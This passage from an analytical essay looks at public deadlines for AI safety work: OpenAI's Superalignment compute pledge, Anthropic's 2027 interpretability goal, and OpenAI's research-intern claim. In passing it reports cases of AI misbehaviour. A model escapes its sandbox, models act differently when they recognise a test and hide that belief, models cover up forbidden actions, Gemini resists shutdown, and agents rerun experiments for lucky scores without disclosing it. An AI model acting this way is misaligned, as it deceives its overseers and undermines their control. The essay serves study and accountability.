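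Leike told Filan that "compute secured to date" meant all the computing power OpenAI had or had ordered by July 2023. He wanted a share large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep the promise while still training leading models. In a post that AIwire quoted, he called the pledge "the largest investment in alignment ever made."

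OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. The source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

To see how much these readings differ, suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The table uses 1% for the early years of the third reading.

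| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, the rest in year four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The first reading gives the team four times as much computing power in total as either of the others. The team lasted only ten months, and by then it should have received about 17 units if the pledge meant 20% every year, or about 4 if it meant 5%. If OpenAI was saving most of the computing power for the end, the team should have received less than 1 unit, and the company could have given it almost nothing and still claimed to be on schedule.

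Saving most of the computing power for the end could have made sense. Some of the chips were still on order in July 2023, and Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods were ready to run on a large scale. The automated alignment researcher would have needed the most computing power, and the team did not expect to finish it until the third year.

Another problem, raised by one of Wiblin's listeners, was that the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept acquiring more. If its capacity had doubled every year, 20 units would have been 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. Five units would have shrunk from 5% to about 0.6%. Leike replied that people should compare the pledge with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase. That comparison is a reasonable measure of how much the research would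 grow, but the listener wanted to know whether safety work was growing faster than the rest of the company's work, which the pledge did not guarantee.

Leike also told Wiblin that the computing power was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team." For example, another team at OpenAI might use much of the allocation to scale up a method that Superalignment had invented. This was sensible, but it made the pledge even harder to check, because OpenAI had not published any rule for which work would count.

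### Refused requests

Kahn's sources said that the team got far less than the promised 20%, and that its share came from OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

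The refusals are more damaging to OpenAI than the missing 20%, because they suggest that the company wasn't just waiting until the team knew how to use the chips. The team was already asking for them, and one source said that the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

This account comes mostly from anonymous people who knew the team's side, and many research teams want more chips than they get. However, Leike publicly made a similar complaint, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research.

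Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, and Sutskever voted in favor. Altman soon returned after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said getting computing power became harder after this, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for it successfully. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

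Both versions are evidence against the idea that a public deadline secures resources. If the five sources are right, the team's computing power depended on one executive's standing, and the deadline could not secure it without him. If the problems existed from the start, the deadline and the pledge together did not secure enough resources even while the company's chief scientist was leading the team.

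One likely reason is that the deadline was four years away, while OpenAI allocated its chips every quarter. Executives could turn the team down in any given quarter without making it obvious that the team would miss its mid-2027 deadline. Refusing chips to a product team would have had clear effects much sooner, because customers were waiting for the products. Superalignment would have had a stronger case if OpenAI had promised it a certain amount of computing power every quarter, because the company would have broken that promise the first time it fell short.

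### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. On May 17, Leike explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

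OpenAI called the change a reorganization. It said it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the work more deeply with its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the research on risks from more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024).

The journalist Aaron Holmes made a case for the new arrangement in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasting it with keeping the researchers "cloistered," but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training new models may find it easier to try their methods on those models, and might even get more computing power than a separate team that has to ask for it.

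But the direction of the research changed too. Leike had told Filan that his team was doing "research on a problem that we don't have yet." In their reply to his resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put much more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing, Kahn reports. That work could also make AI safer, but it was not what OpenAI had recruited people for in 2023.

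Many of the researchers left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman (2024) in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. His count included people outside Superalignment. Leike joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research, and Schulman followed in August, less than three months after taking over the work at OpenAI. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

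Anyone who entered alignment research because of the 2023 announcement and then moved to another safety group was still a gain for the field. OpenAI's failure to deliver the chips wasted some of their time and damaged trust in the company, but did not necessarily drive them out of alignment research.

### Whether the date made any difference

Researchers could have joined the team for reasons other than the deadline. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only seven months before the announcement and would have drawn applicants to almost any new research team. Leike had joined the company in early 2021, long before the deadline, because he thought it "would be the best place in the world to do this research," as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Recruits in 2023 could also expect to work with Sutskever, one of the best-known scientists in AI, and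 use an enormous amount of computing power.

The biggest expansion of alignment work at OpenAI came from commercial value, not a public deadline. The work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Leike told Wiblin that by mid-2023 probably more than 100 people were working on it, up from three to five two years earlier. He told Filan that ChatGPT's success had created a lot of work on improving the method. Superalignment, which had a public deadline, grew from about 20 people to about 25.

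This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the deadline, because product work would probably have grown faster in any case. Superalignment was studying a problem with no customers yet, and a deadline is supposed to make up for the lack of commercial pressure on such research. The deadline may have helped a little, but clearly not enough for Superalignment to compete with a successful product.

A frightening incident can also move resources. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company's new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This 20% covers watching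 AI systems at work, so it is not comparable to the 20% pledged for research in 2023. Still, immediate danger led OpenAI to slow down its main business for safety, which a deadline four years away had not done.

The deadline probably didn't cause the Superalignment team's downfall. OpenAI later disbanded its mission alignment team too, moving the seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team had a different job, promoting the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and it had no comparable research deadline.

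An organization could fairly easily measure how a deadline affects recruitment. It could write two versions of a job advertisement that describe the same problem, leaders, pay and computing power, and include the deadline in only one. It could then show each version to a random half of potential applicants and compare how many qualified people applied and how many of them were new to alignment. This would require a deadline that the organization had not yet announced, since otherwise people who saw the other version might know about it. Asking new employees why they came would be easier but less reliable, because people often don't know which part of an offer persuaded them.

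Testing the effect on computing power is harder, because few companies have enough safety teams for a proper experiment. As a first step, OpenAI could release quarterly figures on how much computing power each research team had requested and received, so that outsiders could see whether Superalignment did better than other teams after July 2023. But they still could not separate the deadline's effect from that of the pledge that came with it. To do that, a company with several dated safety goals would have to promise a fixed amount of computing power for some of them, chosen at random, and give the other teams only a date. If the teams with only a date kept requesting chips and being turned down, that would show that the promise of resources mattered more than the deadline.

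## Whether announced dates promise too much

Announced dates tend to be too early. People underestimate how long their own work will take, and organizations gain from naming ambitious dates. Safety organizations also often choose a date because they will need the result by then, whether or not they can achieve it in time. A researcher who joins a team because it plans to solve a problem within four years therefore has good reason to ask how the team chose that deadline.

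### How people misjudge their own work

Psychologists call it the planning fallacy when people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honors theses when they would hand them in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average of 48.6 days, which was still too short. Fewer than a third finished by the date they thought most likely. These averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was even longer.

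In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students about ordinary assignments, which they expected to finish in 5.8 days but finished in 10.7. The students were 74% sure on average that they would meet their predictions, but they did so only 37% of the time. Warning some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

A third group of students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, while only 7% were about earlier projects and 3% were about possible obstacles. In another experiment, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction. AI safety researchers would find this remedy hard to use, because nobody has finished a project like aligning superintelligence.

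Professionals working in groups make the same mistake. Buehler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which engineers at power stations consistently underestimated how long their teams would take to overhaul equipment.

The problem is worse when a plan has several steps. Suppose a team wants a tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models. It has to invent a method that works on a small model, extend it to the company's largest model, show that it catches flaws planted on purpose, and lower its running cost enough to use it before every release. If each step independently has an 80% chance of being done in time, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A manager who hears "probably" from four people could easily announce a date that the team will probably miss. For an 80% chance overall, each step would need a chance of about 95%.

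The steps in a real project are rarely independent. A shortage of chips could delay all four, and a very good engineer could speed them all up. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the overall chance is between 41% and 80%.

One of Buehler's findings looks more favorable to deadlines. When somebody else set the due date for an assignment, 81% of students met it, although only 39% finished by the earlier date they had predicted. But teachers set due dates after watching previous classes do similar work, and researchers setting a deadline have no such record to go on. A student who is short of time can also hand in a less thorough essay, whereas a less thorough research result may be useless.

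### What organizations gain from bold dates

In 1969 the mayor of Montreal announced a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics, but the roof was not in place until 1989. Buehler and colleagues blame economic problems, strikes and construction delays. They also say that promoters of large public projects may deliberately give optimistic dates to win political approval.

Announcing an early date may help an AI company attract recruits, investors and attention. The company gets these benefits on the day of the announcement, while any embarrassment over missing the date comes years later, perhaps under different leaders.

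Announced dates can be too optimistic even when every company estimates honestly. Suppose five companies estimate that the same problem will take them 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 years. The company with the three-year estimate has the most impressive date and is the most likely to publish it. The public then hears the most optimistic estimate and has no way of knowing about the other four.

### Dates set by need

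A need-based date can be too early even if nobody has misjudged the work or tried to impress anyone. A town that expects a flood in March needs its barrier by March, even if the builders say it will take until August. The March deadline is based on how urgent the barrier is, not how long it will take to build. OpenAI's four-year deadline for Superalignment was partly need-based.

Anthropic's goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 is a purer example. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" worked.

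He still forecast that the mature version of these tools, which he called an "MRI for AI," would arrive between 2030 and 2035. That range starts two years after the end of 2027, the latest date the goal allows.

Amodei set the goal because very advanced AI might exist by 2027. If it does, Anthropic will have to check very advanced models, and meeting the goal will be nearly the same as achieving the MRI. A defender could say that the goal was only a stage on the way to the MRI, since detecting most problems is easier than diagnosing them in very advanced AI, but that defense is weak unless such AI arrives after 2027.

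Anthropic was also a long way from the goal in 2025. In one medium-sized model, it had found over 30 million "features," which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so this was perhaps 3% of them at most. The company had traced only a few of the circuits that connect features into steps of reasoning, and it expected each model to contain millions of circuits.

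A practical test had gone better. One group of researchers deliberately trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools.

The need for the tools explains Amodei's early date better than salesmanship does. He had something to gain from an early date, since he was also recruiting for Anthropic's team, but someone trying to oversell the research is unlikely to have included a forecast of five to ten years in the same essay.

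### What the wording leaves open

"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as missed problems. Suppose a tool checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which 20 are real. It detects 90% of the real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. It will find 18 of the 20 real problems but also raise 49 false alarms, so nearly three of every four warnings will be wrong.

False alarms are a serious problem in interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular interpretability methods produce equally plausible explanations for neural networks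 with random settings, which have not learned anything. Researchers should therefore test a tool on such networks before calling it reliable.

"Most" could mean more than half of all problems, or the ones that matter most. A tool that caught 60 out of 100 problems would meet the goal on a simple count, even if those 60 were all minor and it missed every case of deliberate deception. Nobody can make that count, because it would have to include undiscovered problems. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws and counting how many the tool finds, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

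Amodei gave some idea of what he meant by "problems" when he described his long-term hope for a "brain scan" of a model. The scan would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws that let users get around the model's safety training, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses. He did not say whether the 2027 goal covered the whole list, or whether interpretability had to find problems that tests requiring fewer resources would miss. Anthropic included the latter condition in its Roadmap goal on alignment.

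He may have had a good reason to be vague. In the same essay he argued against laws requiring such checkups, because the practice was so new that it was unclear what companies should be required to do. A company can't set a precise standard for a checkup that nobody has designed yet. But the company could still have said whether "by 2027" meant the start or the end of that year, a difference of twelve months when the earlier date was only twenty months away.

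### What researchers have learned since

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably detect deception in superintelligent AI, though he had once believed it might. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead." The case for interpretability is that a deceptive AI can fake what it says much more easily than it can fake its internal workings. Nanda agreed that tests of a model's behavior have deep flaws, but he thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Its best tools make errors that researchers don't know how to remove, and models store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Nanda recommended combining several imperfect methods.

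This is weaker evidence against Amodei's goal than it first appears. Nanda was writing about AI far smarter than people, and he was asking for very high reliability, tentatively a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool could fall well short of that standard and still detect most problems in the models of 2027. Nanda also said he could not predict what would happen once large numbers of advanced AI systems were doing the research.

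By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, a goal that still felt "far out of reach" (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). They planned to work on specific safety problems instead, and to measure progress with tasks that could show whether a method was useful.

The DeepMind team had learned this from sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic had used to find its 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into separate concepts. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks reproduced the original activity, and learned little about whether they were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers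 already knew what they wanted to find.

The team's favorite example, described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behavior had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user." They then subtracted the difference while the model was running to make it less likely to identify the situation as a test. The rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%.

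This was real progress toward Amodei's goal, since looking inside a commercial model had exposed a problem that ordinary tests missed. But it fell short of the checkup he had described. A routine scan has to find problems that nobody has thought of, and this work began with a researcher wondering what would happen if the model treated a conversation as one with real users.

Anthropic later built a tool better suited to that. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description carries information about the activity. The researchers used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where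 the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They had to confirm their findings by other methods because the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions.

The most hopeful recent work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misunderstood why networks are hard to read. Most believed that a network with too few neurons, its basic computing units, packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata found that much of the apparent mess in an early image model came from fixable faults in its design and from weak tools. In preliminary checks of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7%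 of neurons.

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

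Understanding what a neuron does is also not enough to catch a dangerous model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat a keyword search but usually did worse than ordinary classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were more useful for helping an auditor find behaviors deliberately hidden in a model.

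### Where the goal stands

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed the team to help find out why. The written reasoning models produce before answering was also becoming a poorer guide to what they were doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

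The goal has therefore become harder since Amodei set it. When a model writes down less of its thinking, people who read its output catch fewer problems, so researchers have to catch more of them through interpretability.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

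As of December 5, 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have declared the goal met, changed its date or dropped it. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly miss the goal, because a tool that reliably detected most problems would surely be good enough for a primary line of defense. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has almost thirteen months. Success by then looks unlikely if "reliably" and "most" are read strictly, though fast progress in AI makes this prediction less certain. If they are read loosely, Anthropic could probably make a case for success next year.

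### The defense of stretch goals

An organization can be right to aim for a date that it will probably miss. Suppose a company could build either a rough tool quickly or a thorough tool slowly, but doesn't know whether dangerous AI will arrive in 2027 or 2032. The table gives made-up probabilities that each tool will be ready in time.

| Plan | If the danger comes in 2027 | If the danger comes in 2032 |
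|---|---|---|
| Rough tool, built quickly | 20% | 40% |
| Thorough tool, built slowly | 2% | 80% |

If the company is 80% sure that the danger will come in 2027, the rough tool has a 24% overall chance of being ready in time, and the thorough tool has about an 18% chance. The company should build the rough tool and aim for 2027, although it will probably fail. A date of 2032 would be much easier to meet, but it would steer the researchers toward a tool that would probably arrive too late.

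If the company thinks the two dates are equally likely, the thorough tool becomes the better choice, with a 41% chance against the rough tool's 30%. With these numbers, the early date makes sense only if the company is at least 69% confident that the danger will come early. So anyone who defends a need-based date also has to defend the forecast behind it.

An early target is easier to justify when partial progress is useful. Amodei argued that this is true of interpretability, because each advance lets researchers find more of a model's problems. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports him, since it helped Anthropic test a model years before anyone expected researchers to be able to examine a model's internals fully.

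This defense works only if the organization says what kind of date it is announcing. It could say, "We need this tool by the end of 2027, because our models may be dangerous without it. We think we have a one-in-five chance of finishing it by then." Readers would know that the work was urgent and that they should not count on the result. Amodei explained the need and gave a longer-term forecast in separate passages of his essay, but he gave no probability of meeting the goal. Someone who saw only the sentence about 2027 could reasonably have taken it as an estimate. Anthropic has since published confidence levels for some of its Roadmap goals, so it could have published one for this goal too.

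An unexplained date can do harm because other people make plans around it. A government that expects companies to have a working brain scan by 2027 may put off requiring other protections. Amodei thought such scans would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models. An organization that announces a need-based date should therefore say what it will do if the need arises before the research is finished.

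One option is to delay the date by which the research is needed. In 2025 Amodei hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic acted more directly in November 2026, delaying the training of its next model and pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Unlike the town in the flood example, which can't postpone March, an AI company has some control over when the danger arrives because it builds the dangerous technology itself.

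### Whether the date tied the team to one method

A team that has promised a result may stick with the approach it had in mind at the time, even after a better one appears. In April 2025 Amodei was especially excited about tracing circuits, and a team determined to justify that excitement might have kept tracing them until the end of 2027.

Anthropic's team turned to monitoring models and investigating specific misbehavior, work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The goal allowed this change because it covered a field of research rather than a single technique.

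The date may even have encouraged the team to look for quicker results, but Lindsey attributes the change to the misbehaving models and the declining value of their written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, apparently without a public deadline. Both teams were probably responding mainly to what they had learned about the old methods and to new problems created by more capable models.

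The wording could still cause a milder kind of lock-in, because only interpretability can meet the goal. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down by reading the model's written reasoning, without having to look inside the model. The reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing its math problems took priority over the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. If Anthropic found most of its models' problems that way in 2027, it would have the safety it wanted but still miss the goal as Amodei wrote it. A goal of detecting most model problems by any method would avoid this lock-in.

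## Who checks whether a deadline was met

A public deadline makes an organization accountable only if outsiders can find out whether it delivered and can act on what they find. That requires a clear result, a date, a judge, evidence that outsiders can see, and a consequence. Even a good judge can't do much if the evidence is secret, or if the goal is so vague that evidence can't show whether it was met.

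Suppose a company promises that by December 31 its monitoring program will catch 90% of attempts by AI agents to switch off their own activity logs. If it never explains what counts as an attempt, it can leave out the subtle ones. If nobody kept a copy of the promise, it may be able to move the date to March unnoticed. It might announce a score of 93% without publishing the attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test was hard. The people who built the program might also have graded it. And if a university group later shows that the true figure is 60%, the company can acknowledge the finding without changing anything.

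OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern is a good test of each link because the date has arrived, the company has published its evidence, and outsiders have tested similar systems. It is a capability goal, about what AI can do rather than whether it is safe, though OpenAI presents it as serving alignment too.

### What OpenAI promised in October 2025

In the livestream announcing the goal (OpenAI, 2025), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described "quite capable AI research interns" that would "meaningfully accelerate" the company's researchers by September 2026, using significant computing power. By March 2028, OpenAI wanted a fully automated researcher that could deliver larger research projects. Altman wrote at the time that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

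Both men said they were publishing the dates to be transparent. Pachocki said OpenAI already used them for internal planning and might be quite wrong about them. Altman thought the public had an interest in knowing, and added that the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably." Another reason he gave later in the livestream was that people use the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean too many different things. He found it more useful to name an automated researcher as the goal, give a date "and define what that means."

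OpenAI's description of the intern was vague. A human intern may take a week to get a computer working or may write a publishable paper over the summer. "Meaningfully accelerate" could mean that research goes 5% faster or twice as fast. The date was clear to within a few weeks, but OpenAI named no outside judge and no consequence for failure.

### How OpenAI graded itself

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements." It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference on September 29 (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

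The September definition is more precise than the October description in that it specifies a task length, three eight-hour days. That is almost five times as long as the tasks of about five hours that Pachocki said OpenAI's models could handle in October 2025, so the company had not simply relabeled what it already had. But the new definition leaves out speeding up researchers, which was the intern's whole purpose in October. OpenAI did say that its findings fit an impression "many of us have internally" that agents are making research faster, but it warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures.

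Most of those figures show how much OpenAI's researchers use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

| Figure | What it measures | Does it bear on the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | How long agents run | No, only usage |
| More than $600 of agent use a day for the median researcher, and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | The price of running the agents | No, only usage |
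| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Research activity | Barely, since OpenAI also had more chips |
| Success rates by task length, January to July | How often agents complete tasks | Yes |
| Human intervention in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | How much steering agents need | Yes, but for tasks shorter than "a few days" |

An agent-workday here means eight hours of running time, so a single agent left on around the clock logs three every day, whether or not it produces anything useful. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for every human one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the number as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

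The spending figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI calculated them at the prices it charges customers, and an agent that fails five times before succeeding costs more than one that succeeds on its first try.

OpenAI's success rates are the most relevant evidence. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are common in research, and this could make a large difference. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 10, and the other 50 are uncertain, their success rate is 80% without the uncertain tasks and could be as low as 40% with them.

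The definition says the intern works under human direction, so human intervention in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks does not contradict OpenAI's claim. But that phrase makes the goal hard to fail. It covers both an agent that needs one hint in three days, which would save a researcher much time, and one that needs correcting every 20 minutes, which would not.

OpenAI could have tested the definition more directly. It could have given agents 50 well-defined jobs that had each taken its researchers two to four days, with the same instructions and an hour of human help allowed on each, and then published how many results the researchers accepted. If it had also announced a pass mark in October 2025, say 35 out of 50, outsiders could have checked whether it met the deadline.

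None of OpenAI's figures separates alignment research from its other research, so the announcement did not show how much of the agents' work had gone into making AI safer. The company may still be right that an automated researcher will help with alignment.

### What outside tests found

Outsiders have found that AI agents can do impressive research on well-defined problems. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a method that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, although no agent invented a fundamentally new method.

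There is also some evidence on alignment research, though it comes from one of OpenAI's competitors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had agents work on how to supervise a strong model with a weak one, the problem behind the Superalignment team's best-known research. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers.

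Agents do much worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional GPU credit. The people who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

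The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected them to get stuck on errors. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

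The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Those factors probably don't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, by the time Epoch AI published the next test.

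That test, by the research group Epoch AI, measured whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had apparently memorized the human paper, and it still did not fully match the original result.

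The models' reports were also misleading. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and Sol's write-up did not mention this at all. This matters for OpenAI's goal even though the test was harder than the definition requires. A supervisor who has to check every result for such tricks saves much less time than one who can trust the intern's reports.

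Epoch AI and Kirgis tested open-ended research, whereas OpenAI claimed success only on well-defined tasks, so their results don't refute OpenAI's claim. The agents' engineering skills make the claim more believable. OpenAI probably did meet the goal as it defined it in September. It is less clear whether it met the goal Pachocki described in October, because nobody outside the company can tell how much faster its research now goes.

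### Journalists, forecasters and evaluators

Journalists were the first outsiders to judge OpenAI's claim, and they had only the company's announcement to work from. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reported that the project was on schedule and had hit its target. Fortune (2026) was more careful, reporting that the project had succeeded by OpenAI's "own metrics." Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result.

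Gear Live suggested ignoring the agents' running costs and watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. This would be a reasonable check on the October promise to speed up research, but not a conclusive one, because a company can also release better models faster by buying more chips.

Even a careful journalist may find little to check. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and The Decoder reported that Sol had done this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said the work had saved its researchers several weeks, which would make it one of the best examples of what an automated intern can do. But they found no mention of Sol's contribution in the model's 81-page system card, where outsiders would expect to find it.

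Journalists can check an organization's promises much better when insiders talk to them. People familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it had promised, which is how the public found out. This kind of check depends on someone being unhappy enough to risk talking to a reporter, and it works better for a broken promise of resources than for an ambiguous research result.

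Forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold could also help. Their users estimate the chance that something will happen, and whoever writes the question has to say in advance how to settle it. That can be hard, as the Superalignment team's mid-2027 date shows. It is easy to settle whether OpenAI has announced that it solved the core problems of superintelligence alignment, but that question makes OpenAI the judge again. Settling whether OpenAI has actually solved them would take a panel of experts, who may disagree. Trying to write the question is still useful, because a goal that nobody can turn into a fair question is too vague to hold anyone to. The forecasts could also give outsiders warning of a likely failure long before the date.

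Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but for an independent organization, can see evidence that journalists and forecasters cannot. METR's team at Anthropic is the main example so far. According to Anthropic's October announcement, the company cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a review in which METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A similar review of a research goal might find that the company met the goal but used a weak test, which would be more informative than a pass or fail.

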